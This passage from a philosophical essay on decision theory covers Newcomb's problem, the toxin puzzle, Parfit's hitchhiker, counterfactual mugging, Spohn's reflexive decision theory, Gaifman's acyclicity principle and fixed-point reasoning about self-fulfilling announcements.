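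Causal theorists think one-boxers confuse evidence of a good result with a means of getting it. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* illustrates this with two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Both hold $100 if an accurate predictor expected the player to choose Lefty, and both hold $10 if the predictor expected Righty. An evidential theorist would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. But a friend who could see inside the boxes would think this a waste of money, since Righty holds the same sum. According to Gallow, the player controls how much money they should expect to find, and mistakes this for control over how much is there.

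The evidential theorist answers that a player who pays $50 for Lefty ends up with $50, while a player who takes Righty for free ends up with $10.

### Why the one-boxers are richer

The same answer is available in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. David Lewis, a causal theorist, put the challenge in the title of a 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the usual reply is that the problem rewards irrationality. Wolfgang Spohn gave this reply for decades, but he writes in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that it had come to sound self-pitying.

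In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends the reply by separating people who do well because of their opportunities from those who do well because of their decisions. Most one-boxers find the closed box full, so they take $1,000,000 when they could have taken $1,001,000. Most two-boxers find it empty and take $1,000, the most available to them. On this view, comparing their winnings is like comparing the wealth of two investors who started with different fortunes.

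Which group would be richer also depends on what we imagine changing. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks how much people would earn on average if everyone followed the same theory, perhaps because schools taught it. If the predictor goes by age, sex and education, teaching people evidential decision theory doesn't change her predictions, and they lose $1,000 each by following it. If she goes by eye movements or brain activity, which a person's decision theory might affect, the teaching could raise their earnings. With these prizes, it does so if it raises the chance of a one-box prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. With some predictors, people who choose at random would earn even more.

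The statistician Radford Neal (2026) makes a similar distinction between predictors in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He describes realistic set-ups in which the predictor relies on statistical patterns, and argues that the player should take both boxes in them. He thinks a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts to be almost always right. If the simulation is conscious, a deliberating player can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. A player who gives these possibilities equal odds, and wants the real person to have the money, has an expected gain of about ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500 from taking one box instead of both. A causal theorist can accept this calculation, because the simulated player's choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

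*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes a related case in which a causal decision theorist voluntarily loses money to somebody else. If such cases exist, other people have a reason to set them up. This is a response to two-boxers who might say that causal decision theory does its followers no harm in practice because nobody meets such predictors. Specialists still disagree. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

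### Where the self-reference stops

Newcomb's problem is self-referential in one respect. The player is trying to work out what taking one box is worth. That value depends on what is in the closed box, which depends on a prediction of how the player's own reasoning will end.

The payoffs are well defined despite this circularity, because the four amounts in the table are the same however the player reasons. With a perfect predictor, a policy of taking one box yields $1,000,000 and a policy of taking both yields $1,000. A policy of tossing a coin also has a definite value once the rules specify how the predictor treats players who do that.

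### The toxin, the hitchhiker and the coin

In Newcomb's problem, the player collects the money by making the choice the predictor foresaw. In three other cases, by the time the agent has to make the predicted choice, doing so only makes them worse off.

Gregory Kavka published the toxin puzzle in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin causes a few hours of misery but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the prize doesn't depend on whether the person drinks.

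The event to be valued here is "the scanner finds the intention", and its value depends on the later choice of whether to drink. Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $500. The event is then worth $9,500 to someone who will drink and $10,000 to someone who will change their mind at noon. But a person who foresees changing their mind can't sincerely intend to drink and gets nothing, so the full $10,000 goes only to someone who sincerely intends to drink at midnight and doesn't foresee changing their mind.

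In Derek Parfit's 1984 hitchhiker problem, a man is stranded in a desert. A driver who is good at reading faces will take him to town if she believes he will pay her when they arrive, but she can't make him pay once they are there. Suppose the rescue is worth $1 million to him, the fare is $1,000, and the driver's predictions are 99% accurate.

The event "the driver takes the traveller to town" includes the traveller's later choice to pay or refuse. It is worth $999,000 to a traveller who will pay and $1,000,000 to one who will refuse. But the driver rescues 99% of payers and only 1% of refusers. While the traveller is still in the desert, the policy of paying is therefore worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and the policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

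In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and after heads pays $10,000 to an agent who would have handed it over. The event to be valued is "Omega tosses the coin", which contains the choice to pay or refuse after tails. For an agent who would pay, it is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950,

and for an agent who would refuse, it is worth nothing.

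| Case | Choice that the agent makes later | Value if the agent goes through with it | Value if the agent would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle | Drink at noon | $9,500 | $0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay on arrival | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay after tails | $4,950 | $0 |

The figures for the toxin assume that the agent predicts its own behaviour correctly.

The narrower event "the coin lands heads" is worth $10,000 to an agent who would pay after tails and nothing to one who would refuse, although neither makes a choice after heads. Because the value depends on what the agent would have done after tails, Omega must know that choice. The value is still well defined, because every policy leads to a definite payment for each outcome of the coin.

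### Choosing by policy

In all three cases, an agent does better with a policy of making the choice that is worse for it at the time. It could secure this policy by making the alternative even worse. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. After tails, paying the $100 would then be cheaper than refusing. But in his story, the agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign such a contract.

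Those who favour choosing by policy think the agent should pay anyway. One participant in the discussion of Nesov's case asks us to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells us that it would have given us $10,000, but it predicted that we would refuse to pay $100 if the coin landed tails. We would then wish we were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, we should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when the coin lands tails.

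Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built functional decision theory, set out in a 2017 paper, around a similar idea. According to Schwarz, they think we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. They apply this even to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The player can see the million, so taking one box no longer provides useful evidence, and evidential theorists take both. Yet players disposed to take one box do better, because the predictor usually fills that box for them.

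Many people who take one box may be reasoning about policies without realising it. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class were evidential theorists. After discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both boxes were transparent. They had been persuaded by the thought that a commitment to one box would make the million likely.

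The objection to choosing by policy is that the agent accepts a loss after learning that it will gain nothing in return. After tails, the agent can no longer get the $10,000. At noon, the scan is already complete, and the hitchhiker in town is already safe. Causal and evidential theorists both refuse at this stage, because accepting the loss would neither cause anything good nor provide evidence of it.

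This objection seems weaker against the hitchhiker than against the agent who pays Omega. A traveller who pays was almost certainly rescued because he was going to pay, so his policy has actually benefited him. The agent who hands Omega $100 has gained nothing from its policy and never will. It can justify the payment only from its standpoint before the toss, and it has to explain why that standpoint should still count. Meacham's cohesive rule, under which Eve should follow the plan she would have bound herself to at the start, needs the same explanation.

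A causal theorist can accept part of the argument for policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which it is rational, before the predictor arrives, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take one box when the time comes to choose. Likewise, the hitchhiker would be wise to make himself trustworthy, even though this will lead him to pay $1,000 when paying gains him nothing.

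### When another predictor rewards the opposite policy

The best policy is harder to identify if the agent might meet other predictors. Another participant in the discussion of Nesov's case invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) on average and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

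Supporters of paying reply that Omega has appeared, whereas nobody has any reason to believe in No-mega. But an agent that uses everything it has learned also knows that the coin landed tails, so it has no reason to pay. This defense of paying works only if the agent takes account of Omega's arrival but ignores the result of the toss.

Schwarz constructs a similar case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills the closed box if she thinks the player would take both boxes in the original problem, and leaves it empty if she thinks the player would take one. Everyone should take both boxes here. Two-boxers in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and one-boxers leave with $1,000. If the predictors are perfect and players are equally likely to face either problem, two-boxers average $501,000 and one-boxers $500,500.

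One of Schwarz's readers objected that vengeful demons are rare, while people decide whether to trust each other all the time, so the one-boxer's disposition would be an advantage in ordinary life. Schwarz replied that such cases may be less common than they look, because real people also care about their reputations, morality and the other person. For example, someone who would feel ashamed to cheat the driver already has a reason to pay her, without adopting a new decision theory.

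### Spohn's reflexive decision theory

Spohn tries to justify taking one box without giving up causal decision theory. An ordinary causal model of Newcomb's problem has variables for the player's act, the prediction and the money. Arrows run from the act and the prediction to the money, but no arrow connects the act with the prediction. The act has no causes in the model, and the player calculates as if the prediction were independent of it.

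The predictor bases her forecast on how the player makes decisions. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the causal theorist's model of the problem leaves out this decision process.

Spohn adds it in four steps.

1. The agent includes its own decision situations in the model, both the present one and any that it expects to face later. A decision situation is the set of beliefs, desires and intentions that leads to an act. Each act in the model has one decision situation as its direct cause.
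2. The agent draws arrows from each decision situation to anything else it affects. An intention can show in a person's face or on a brain scan before they act on it. In the toxin puzzle, a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. In Newcomb's problem, Spohn suggests, a commitment to one box causes both the prediction and the act.
3. The agent simplifies the model by removing its present decision situation, which it already knows. Because this was a common cause of the act and the prediction, the two remain connected. Spohn represents the connection by an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow doesn't mean that the act changes the past. It stands in for the common cause that the agent has removed.
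4. The agent maximises expected utility in the simplified model. The prediction now varies with the act, so the agent takes one box.

Spohn reaches the evidential theorist's answer, but he doesn't treat every correlation as relevant to the choice. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Refusing a cigarette would be evidence of good health without improving it, and Spohn thinks someone who wants to smoke should do so. Suppose instead that the desire to smoke causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. The person's own decision situation is the common cause of smoking and cancer only in the second case.

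Ellery Eells had already included decision situations in a model of Newcomb's problem, and concluded that the player should take both boxes. In his model, some earlier, unknown factor influences both the player's decision situation and the prediction. So a player who knows their own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from their choice. The two models differ on whether the decision causes the prediction or shares a cause with it.

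Spohn's model requires the player to have decided before the predictor looks. This fits the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so a person who has decided by midnight drinks at noon. This resembles resolute choice. In his model, as in all the others, a person who leaves the decision until noon does not drink.

But players in Newcomb's problem may first hear of it when the boxes are already full. Spohn answers that they were committed to taking one box all along and discover this by deliberating. Similarly, most people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa, though they have never considered the question. He admits that this answer may be the weak part of his account.

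His critics have concentrated on this point. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different one. Schwarz accepts that an agent that has bound itself to take one box will do so, but denies that it decides to. When it reaches the boxes, it is only carrying out a plan, so its behaviour can't show what a rational person would choose there.

Participants in the online discussion *reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* disputed whether people can commit themselves in this way. One complained that Spohn assumes they can without arguing for it, and said that a remembered commitment is only one consideration among others when the time to act comes. Another replied that he often does things because he decided to earlier, whatever he feels at the moment. He also argued that the toxin puzzle is inconsistent if a rational person always reconsiders at noon, because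 then no scanner could read at midnight what they will do.

The predictor's record gives Spohn's view some support but doesn't establish it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, something about most players must indicate their choice before she fills the boxes. The description of Newcomb's problem doesn't settle whether that is a commitment, as Spohn supposes, or the unknown factor in Eells's model.

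Spohn has since extended the theory to agents who expect their preferences to change. In 2012, he thought that nobody knew the correct rule for a series of decision situations, though Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle need only one situation. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he describes a rule he later worked out, called reflective choice. A sophisticated agent only predicts its later preferences, but Spohn's agent also judges whether they would be an improvement. For example, someone may welcome the taste for good wine they expect to acquire, but try to resist the preferences they expect to have in old age.

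### A box that holds utility

Now suppose the predictor replaces the million dollars with a prize stated in utility. If she expects the player to take only the closed box, she will put in something that brings the player's utility to twice what it will end up being. Death has a utility of 0, and the player's present life has a utility of 1.

Let u be the final utility of a player who takes one box. The prize brings the player's final utility to 2u, so u = 2u. The only finite solution is u = 0. To keep her word, the predictor would have to put something in the box that made the player's life exactly as bad as death.

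We could instead read the offer as a gift that adds twice the player's final utility to their present life. Then u = 1 + 2u, which gives u = −1. The gift would have to lower the player's utility by 2, leaving them worse off than if they had died.

Neither reading affects a player who takes both boxes, as the predictor foresaw. The player finds the closed box empty and keeps their present life plus $1,000, and the predictor's rule remains true because the predictor never has to apply it. But to compare the two options, even this player has to know what taking only the closed box would have been worth. Here the payoff table gives that value as an equation, rather than as the $1,000,000 of the original problem. If no desirable prize solves the equation, perfect foresight doesn't help the predictor.

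Other promises of this kind have a sensible solution. If the box adds half of the player's final utility u, then u = 1 + u/2, so u = 2 and the gift is worth 1. Like the bank that guarantees a customer's balance, the predictor must predict what the player will do with the gift, as well as which boxes they will take.

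## Excluding one's own choice from deliberation

Even an ordinary cash prize, with no prediction involved, can fail to work as intended if winning it depends on the agent's reasons for choosing. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, describes such a prize and argues that a deliberating agent should ignore it. Omega's promises also depend on what the agent chooses, so the same treatment might apply to them.

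### A bonus for acting irrationally

Mr. Z. shows Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam may take the left-hand box for $10 or both for $20. Before Adam chooses, Mr. Z. promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Adam is sure that Mr. Z. is honest, reasons perfectly and knows everything relevant.

For Gaifman, a choice is rational if the agent believes that no other option would bring more, and irrational if the agent believes that some other option would. Without the bonus, Adam should take both boxes, so taking one seems irrational and seems to bring $110 with the bonus. But if Adam takes one box because he expects $110, he is choosing what he believes is best, so his choice is rational and he gets only $10. He might then take both boxes as the irrational choice, hoping for $120, but any choice he makes to win the bonus is rational and so doesn't win it. Whichever he chooses, he will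 immediately wish he had chosen the other.

Gaifman compares the offer to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. One response is to classify the sentence as neither true nor false. Adam might similarly conclude that no rational choice can win the bonus, and settle for $20. But if taking both boxes is now his only rational choice, taking one would be irrational and would win the bonus. The same problem arises with the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is neither true nor false, then it is not true, so it seems to be correct.

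Gaifman's solution excludes the bonus condition from Adam's deliberation. Adam compares $20 with $10 and takes both boxes. He knows that taking one box is the worse option, but he cannot infer that doing so would earn the bonus, because while he is still deliberating, the condition describes nothing he could set out to do.

Mr. Z.'s statement differs from the Liar sentence, which is never true or false, because once Adam has acted, anyone can check whether he acted irrationally. If he took one box on a whim, while believing that two would be better, Mr. Z. owes him $100, probably to his surprise. Gaifman likens this to a puzzle about the philosopher G. E. Moore. Other people can say that there is a finch in the garden and that Moore doesn't believe it, but Moore cannot sensibly say so himself.

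Some of Gaifman's readers thought the game was contradictory, since Adam seems to maximise his winnings exactly when he fails to maximise them. Gaifman replies that this follows only if a rational agent can get the bonus. Since a rational agent cannot, the most Adam can win by choosing rationally is $20, and the rules are consistent. Tossing a coin doesn't help him either, because if the toss is rational, it earns no bonus and wins him only $15 on average.

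### A bonus for acting rationally

Now suppose Mr. Z. offers the $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it, for a total of $120. This case resembles the sentence "This sentence is true", which we can call true or false without contradiction, though we have no reason to call it either.

Gaifman thinks Adam should ignore this bonus too, even though he can count on receiving it. Suppose the second box is locked and a locksmith charges $11 to open it. The box holds only $10, so Adam should leave it shut. But if he counts the $100 bonus, either choice comes out rational once he assumes that it is. If hiring the locksmith is rational, it brings $20 − $11 + $100 = $109, compared with $10 for leaving the box shut. If leaving the box shut is rational, it brings $110, compared with $9 for hiring. The bonus therefore cannot help Adam decide. If he ignores it, he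 compares $10 with $9, leaves the box shut, and receives the bonus.

A prediction of the agent's choice can cause the same problem as a bonus. In what Gaifman calls Cassandra's paradox, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Cassandra, who predicts people well, warns Eve that Clive will probably break his promise, but also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve averages Cassandra's opinion with her own prior opinion, giving Cassandra a weight that depends on her record. At a weight of 0.8, lending has an expected utility of −0.86 and refusing has 0, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's second prediction and reduce her weight to 0.7, which raises the expected utility of lending to 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction and raise the weight above 0.8, so Eve should refuse.

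Gaifman answers that Eve cannot let Cassandra's advice guide a choice and also use that choice as evidence of Cassandra's reliability. She should disregard the second prediction, heed the warning and refuse.

### The acyclicity principle

The general rule behind these verdicts is Gaifman's acyclicity principle. An agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to any of the available options, but they "cannot refer in an essential way to the choosing from these options", unless the choice is a signal to someone else. A reference is essential if we cannot restate the reason without it. An example of the exception is someone who meets a friend at the airport so that she will know he chose to come. Reasons may still refer to other people's choices, or to the agent's own past and future choices.

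Adam's reason for taking both boxes, that $20 is more than $10, refers only to his options. His reason for changing his mind is that taking both boxes for the extra money would be rational and would lose him the bonus. This second reason refers to his choosing, so the principle excludes it.

Gaifman also argues for the principle directly, on the grounds that an agent can bring about an act but not its own reasons for the act. If Mr. Z. offers $100 for opening a window, the money is a reason to open it. If he offers $100 for choosing to open it, the agent can only open the window and perhaps make a show of meaning to. It cannot choose to open the window for the sake of having chosen to. Likewise, someone can try not to hurt a friend, but cannot separately try not to hurt the friend intentionally.

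The toxin puzzle tests this argument because its scientist pays for an intention. Gaifman imagines a similar device that Mr. Z. clamps to the agent's head, and holds that nobody can try to have an intention in order to have it. Defenders of resolute choice might disagree, since they think people can make themselves reliable by resolving to do something. Gaifman leaves some room for this by allowing an agent to use one standard to select another for making its choices, provided that no standard applies to itself.

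### Probabilities for one's own acts

The principle implies a rule that Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had already defended, that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. Suppose Adam thinks he is 70% likely to take both boxes. This is an estimate of how he will choose, and he cannot restate it as a claim about the boxes. It therefore cannot be one of his reasons, and he should leave it out of his deliberation. The same reasoning implies Levi's weaker claim that an agent cannot know what it will choose until it has finished deliberating.

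This derivation shows that the agent may not use such a probability as a reason. Most of the dispute is about the further question of whether the agent may have one at all.

The rule also affects opinions about other things. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), points out that if an act X and an event Y are related, the probability of the event fixes the probability of the act:

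P(X) = [P(Y) − P(Y | not X)] / [P(Y | X) − P(Y | not X)].

Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem faces a predictor with 99% accuracy. If the player thinks the closed box is 70% likely to be full, the formula gives (0.7 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or about 70%, as the probability they must assign to taking only that box. To prevent this, Gaifman requires an agent to treat its choice as independent of any event that it thinks the choice has no bearing on.

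Spohn's simplest argument for the rule is that an agent doesn't need probabilities for acts in order to compare them. The only probabilities the agent needs are those of the outcomes given each act. Adam's comparison of $20 with $10 comes out the same whether he is 10% or 90% likely to take both boxes.

A second argument comes from betting. Theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the bets they would accept. Someone who will pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains has a probability of 0.7 for rain, and would pay up to $14 for a ticket that pays $20. The probability is the highest acceptable price divided by the payout.

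An agent's bets on its own acts do not reveal a probability for those acts. In Rabinowicz's illustration of Spohn's argument, an agent has two options, A and B, and A is worth 4 less than B. One ticket costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A. The agent should buy it and do A, because the net gain of 5 exceeds the 4 lost by not doing B. Another ticket costs 4 and pays 6 if the agent does A. Its net gain is only 2, so the agent should refuse it and do B. Both tickets cost two thirds of what they pay, so no ratio of cost to payout separates the bets the agent accepts from those it refuses.

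Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a different betting argument. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and can bet on doing a. It can buy the ticket and then do a, so it should be willing to pay anything up to the full payout. If we read its price as a probability, the agent is certain that it will do a. Levi also holds that an agent's options include only acts it has not ruled out. So b is no longer an option, which leaves no act that the theory of rational choice could be used to reject.

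### Replies to the rule

Rabinowicz accepts that these bets fail to measure a probability, but he blames the method, because offering someone a bet on their own act gives them a new motive and so changes the probability being measured. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), makes the same point about sleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so.

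Rabinowicz also designs a bet that avoids the problem. The agent agrees to trade a ticket that pays out if the agent does a given act. The price is set in advance, and the other party decides later whether the agent must buy or sell. An agent with no idea which it will be has no new motive to do or avoid the act. If it judges such agreements by their worst expected result, it accepts only when the price divided by the payout equals its probability for the act. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain, which makes the bet a poor practical test. Still, it shows that a probability for one's own act can have some connection with betting.

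Hájek has two replies to Levi. First, a rational agent may reasonably doubt that it will choose rationally. Second, even an agent without such doubts may need time to work out which act is rational, and it cannot rule out the others until then.

He also thinks the rule has strange effects. On the afternoon before a dinner, he can be 50% confident that he will order red wine. When he starts to deliberate, he has to drop this probability, though he has learned nothing, and he can assign one again only once he has decided. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the rule also forbids him to assign any probability to her worrying.

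Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that gaps in a rational agent's probabilities are common and harmless. An airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden, considering new evidence. Saying that she is still 75% sure would be misleading, but she has not yet reached another figure. On this account, a diner deliberating about wine is also between opinions. The comparison is imperfect, since Marple has new evidence to process and the diner may have none, but it weakens the complaint that a rational agent can never have such gaps.

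The philosopher James Joyce defends assigning probabilities to one's own acts in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). He thinks agents need beliefs about their own decisions to see themselves as in control. These beliefs can be self-fulfilling, so an agent may adopt them without prior evidence. A person who becomes more confident that they will decide on A thereby gains evidence that they will. But Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. He later added that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do.

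Given these concessions, Liu and Price conclude in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about whether to call an intention a kind of belief. This seems right for ordinary choices, where both sides would have Adam take the $20. Levi even allows that an agent could coherently assign probabilities to its options, as long as it didn't use them to calculate expected utilities.

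### When an inclination is evidence

The disagreement is more than verbal when an agent's inclination to act is evidence about what the act would cause. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) discusses an example by Andy Egan. You are aiming a gun at a king whose death would be good. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. Three people in ten have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, while only 10% of the others do.

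At first you give yourself a 30% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which inclines you to shoot. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, so if you become sure that you will shoot, the value of shooting falls to −5, which inclines you to refrain. Only 12.5% of those who refrain have the lesion, so if you become sure that you will refrain, the value of shooting rises to 7.5.

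Joyce thinks you should not act on any of these figures until you have taken your own inclinations into account. Your deliberation settles when you are 50% confident that you have the lesion. Shooting and refraining are then both worth 0, so you may do either. Under his preferred method of revising beliefs, you have a 40% probability of shooting at that point. You have used the probability of shooting as evidence about your aim, without reasoning that you should shoot because you probably will.

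Gaifman's principle seems to rule this out. If you judge that your choice has no bearing on whether you have the lesion, you must treat the two as independent, and shooting is worth 4. If you judge that it does have a bearing, you can use the 75% figure, and shooting is worth −5. You may not use an estimate of how likely you are to shoot in either case. Joyce's method explains why the decision feels unstable, but it doesn't tell you what to do.

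### Gaifman's verdict on Newcomb's problem

A player in Newcomb's problem also has to judge whether the choice has any bearing on the contents of the closed box. If it has none, the acyclicity principle makes the choice and the contents independent, and the player should take both boxes. The usual argument for taking one box would then be cyclic.

Gaifman nevertheless takes one box. He removes the predictor, because predicting the choice adds a loop that the puzzle doesn't need, and imagines a player who has watched one-boxers grow rich over many rounds. He thinks such a player cannot reasonably claim that the choice has no bearing on the contents, even though the contents are already fixed. Ignoring the record would be like seeing a coin land tails 90 times in 100 and still betting on heads at even odds because the coin is symmetrical.

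This verdict depends on Gaifman's view of what a choice can bear on, and a causal theorist who accepts the principle could take both boxes. Gaifman is stricter about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An identical twin might argue, "My twin reasons as I do, so if I choose to cooperate, so will he." Gaifman rejects this argument because it refers to the arguer's own choice. He would accept cooperation only on independent evidence that the players' acts match. He thinks similarity alone is not such evidence, since tosses of two identical coins are not correlated.

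Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He reads the story as specifying how likely each choice is given the prediction. To work out how likely each prediction is given the choice, the player needs a probability for the prediction, which implies a probability for the player's own choice.

### Which of Omega's promises the principle bars

Gaifman's principle allows an agent to refer to its future choices, so a player deciding about the first card in the card game may use Omega's promise about the value of a star. Levi also lets an agent assign probabilities to what it will choose later if it takes a particular option now. Spohn once considered extending the ban to future choices but had changed his mind by 1999, according to Rabinowicz. An agent that could not predict its later choices would often be unable to reason backwards from them.

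The ban indirectly covers some future choices. The player can draw a second card only after drawing the first. Suppose the deck gives even odds of a star and the player is sure to draw again after a star. If they are 30% confident that they will draw a second card, they must be 60% confident that they will draw the first, and the ban forbids them to assign that probability while they are deciding whether to draw the first card. But Omega's promise concerns an average over histories that begin with a star, so the player needs only the probability of drawing again given a star, which the ban permits.

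Once the star has appeared, the player must make the choice that the promise depended on. In the two-card game with exact promises, stopping after the first star is worth 2 and drawing again is worth the promised 4, so the player can infer that Omega expects them to draw. They should ignore this forecast, as Adam ignores the bonus for acting rationally, and compare 2 with 4. They then draw, and the promise is true even though the forecast played no part in the decision.

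The principle does bar a promise that ties the prize to the value of the player's position when they face the offer. Call this value v, and suppose Omega offers a single card from the even-odds deck and promises that a star is worth 4v. If the player is going to decline, v is 1, so a star would be worth 4 and drawing would be worth 2, and they should draw. If the player is going to draw, v is the value of drawing, which is ½ × 4v = 2v. So v must be 0, a star is no better than death, and they should decline. This is Adam's loop with a prize in utility. A promise of four times the value of stopping avoids the loop, because stopping is one of the player's options and the principle allows reasons to refer to options.

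The player would find such an offer harder to ignore than Adam would. Without the bonus, Adam still knows what is in the boxes. A player who disregards the promise of 4v knows only that trying for the prize carries an even chance of death, and would presumably decline. Mr. Z. can also settle the bonus afterwards whatever Adam does, since he either owes the $100 or doesn't. But if the player draws a star, Omega can keep its promise only by making the prize as bad as death.

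The principle also fails to prevent the contradiction in an endless series of exact promises. Each promise depends only on choices the player will make after the next star, so the references never form a loop, and the player never has to use a forecast of the choice they are making now. Similarly, in an endless list of sentences where each states that all the later ones are untrue, no sentence refers to itself, yet there is no consistent way to label each one true or untrue.

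## Solving for a payoff that agrees with the choice it produces

Gaifman removes the loop between a prize and a choice by keeping the choice out of the agent's reasons. We can also leave the loop in place and solve it, as we did for the predictor who put utility in the closed box. Let x be the level that Omega announces. The agent hears x, responds, and ends up in a position with some value. We write this value as f(x), because it depends on the announcement. Omega's exact promise is true if

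x = f(x).

Such a number is a fixed point of f, meaning that f returns it unchanged.

### How many levels are consistent

Suppose work is worth 80 to an agent and rest is worth 20, but the agent works only when it expects to do badly. It works if Omega announces a level below 50 and rests otherwise. The only possible results are 80 and 20, and announcing either one produces the other, so no announcement comes true.

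Foresight doesn't help Omega, since it already knows how the agent will respond to every number. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an agent that always does the opposite of what a predictor tells it. They conclude that the predictor either is inaccurate or doesn't share its prediction with the agent. Omega could keep its number private, and if the agent works when it hears nothing, Omega can write down 80 and be right.

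A small change to the agent makes a true announcement possible. Suppose that on hearing exactly 50, it tosses a fair coin to decide between work and rest. Its position is then worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 20 = 50, as announced. Omega could instead change the prize by adding a gift worth 30 whatever the agent does. Rest is then worth 50, so announcing 50 is correct, provided that the agent still follows its original rule.

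Other loops have exactly one solution. Suppose a player is sure to win a prize worth 1 unit of utility plus 0.9 times V, the value of playing for it. Then V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. An ordinary game that gives 1 unit per round and continues after each round with probability 0.9 has the same value, because it lasts ten rounds on average.

*Optional stopping* describes a game with too many solutions. The player tosses a fair coin, wins $1 for each head, loses $1 for each tail, and may leave at any time. Let V be the value of the right to go on playing, for someone who cares only about expected winnings. Leaving is worth 0. After another toss, the player has won or lost $1 and still has the right to go on, so

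V = max(0, ½(V + 1) + ½(V − 1)) = max(0, V).

Every number from 0 upwards satisfies this equation. If the right to play is worth $7, then one more toss followed by the same right is also worth $7, and the same is true of $7 million.

The value of the game depends on facts that are not in the equation. If both sides have limited money and the game ends when either runs out, the value is 0. For example, a player with $99 who plans to leave when $1 ahead succeeds 99 times in 100 and loses $99 the other time, so the average gain is 0. With unlimited credit, the same plan succeeds with probability 1, and so does a plan to leave when $1 million ahead, so the value exceeds any finite amount. The equation only relates one toss to the next, so it can hold even if the player never leaves with the winnings. A thrifty policy can fail to be equalizing for the same reason.

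### Conditions that guarantee a solution

The agent that works when the announced level is below 50 and rests when it is 50 or higher has no consistent level because its response jumps. Suppose instead the agent works less and less as the announced level rises from 40 to 60, so that f(x) falls in a straight line from 80 to 20. On that stretch f(x) = 200 − 3x, which equals x when x = 50, so 50 is a consistent level.

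A continuous response always has a fixed point if the announcements and the results lie in the same closed interval. Suppose both lie between 0 and 100, and let f(x) be the result of announcing x. The difference f(x) − x cannot be negative at x = 0 or positive at x = 100. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero at some x, which is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several quantities, such as the levels promised to several agents who affect one another, provided the possible combinations form a closed and bounded set that contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

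Social scientists used the theorem to argue that a forecast about people can be both public and correct, even though people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) made this argument in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election polls that year. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) restates Grunberg and Modigliani's result. If announcing a price P leads to an actual price R(P), and R is continuous and bounded, then some announcement satisfies P = R(P).

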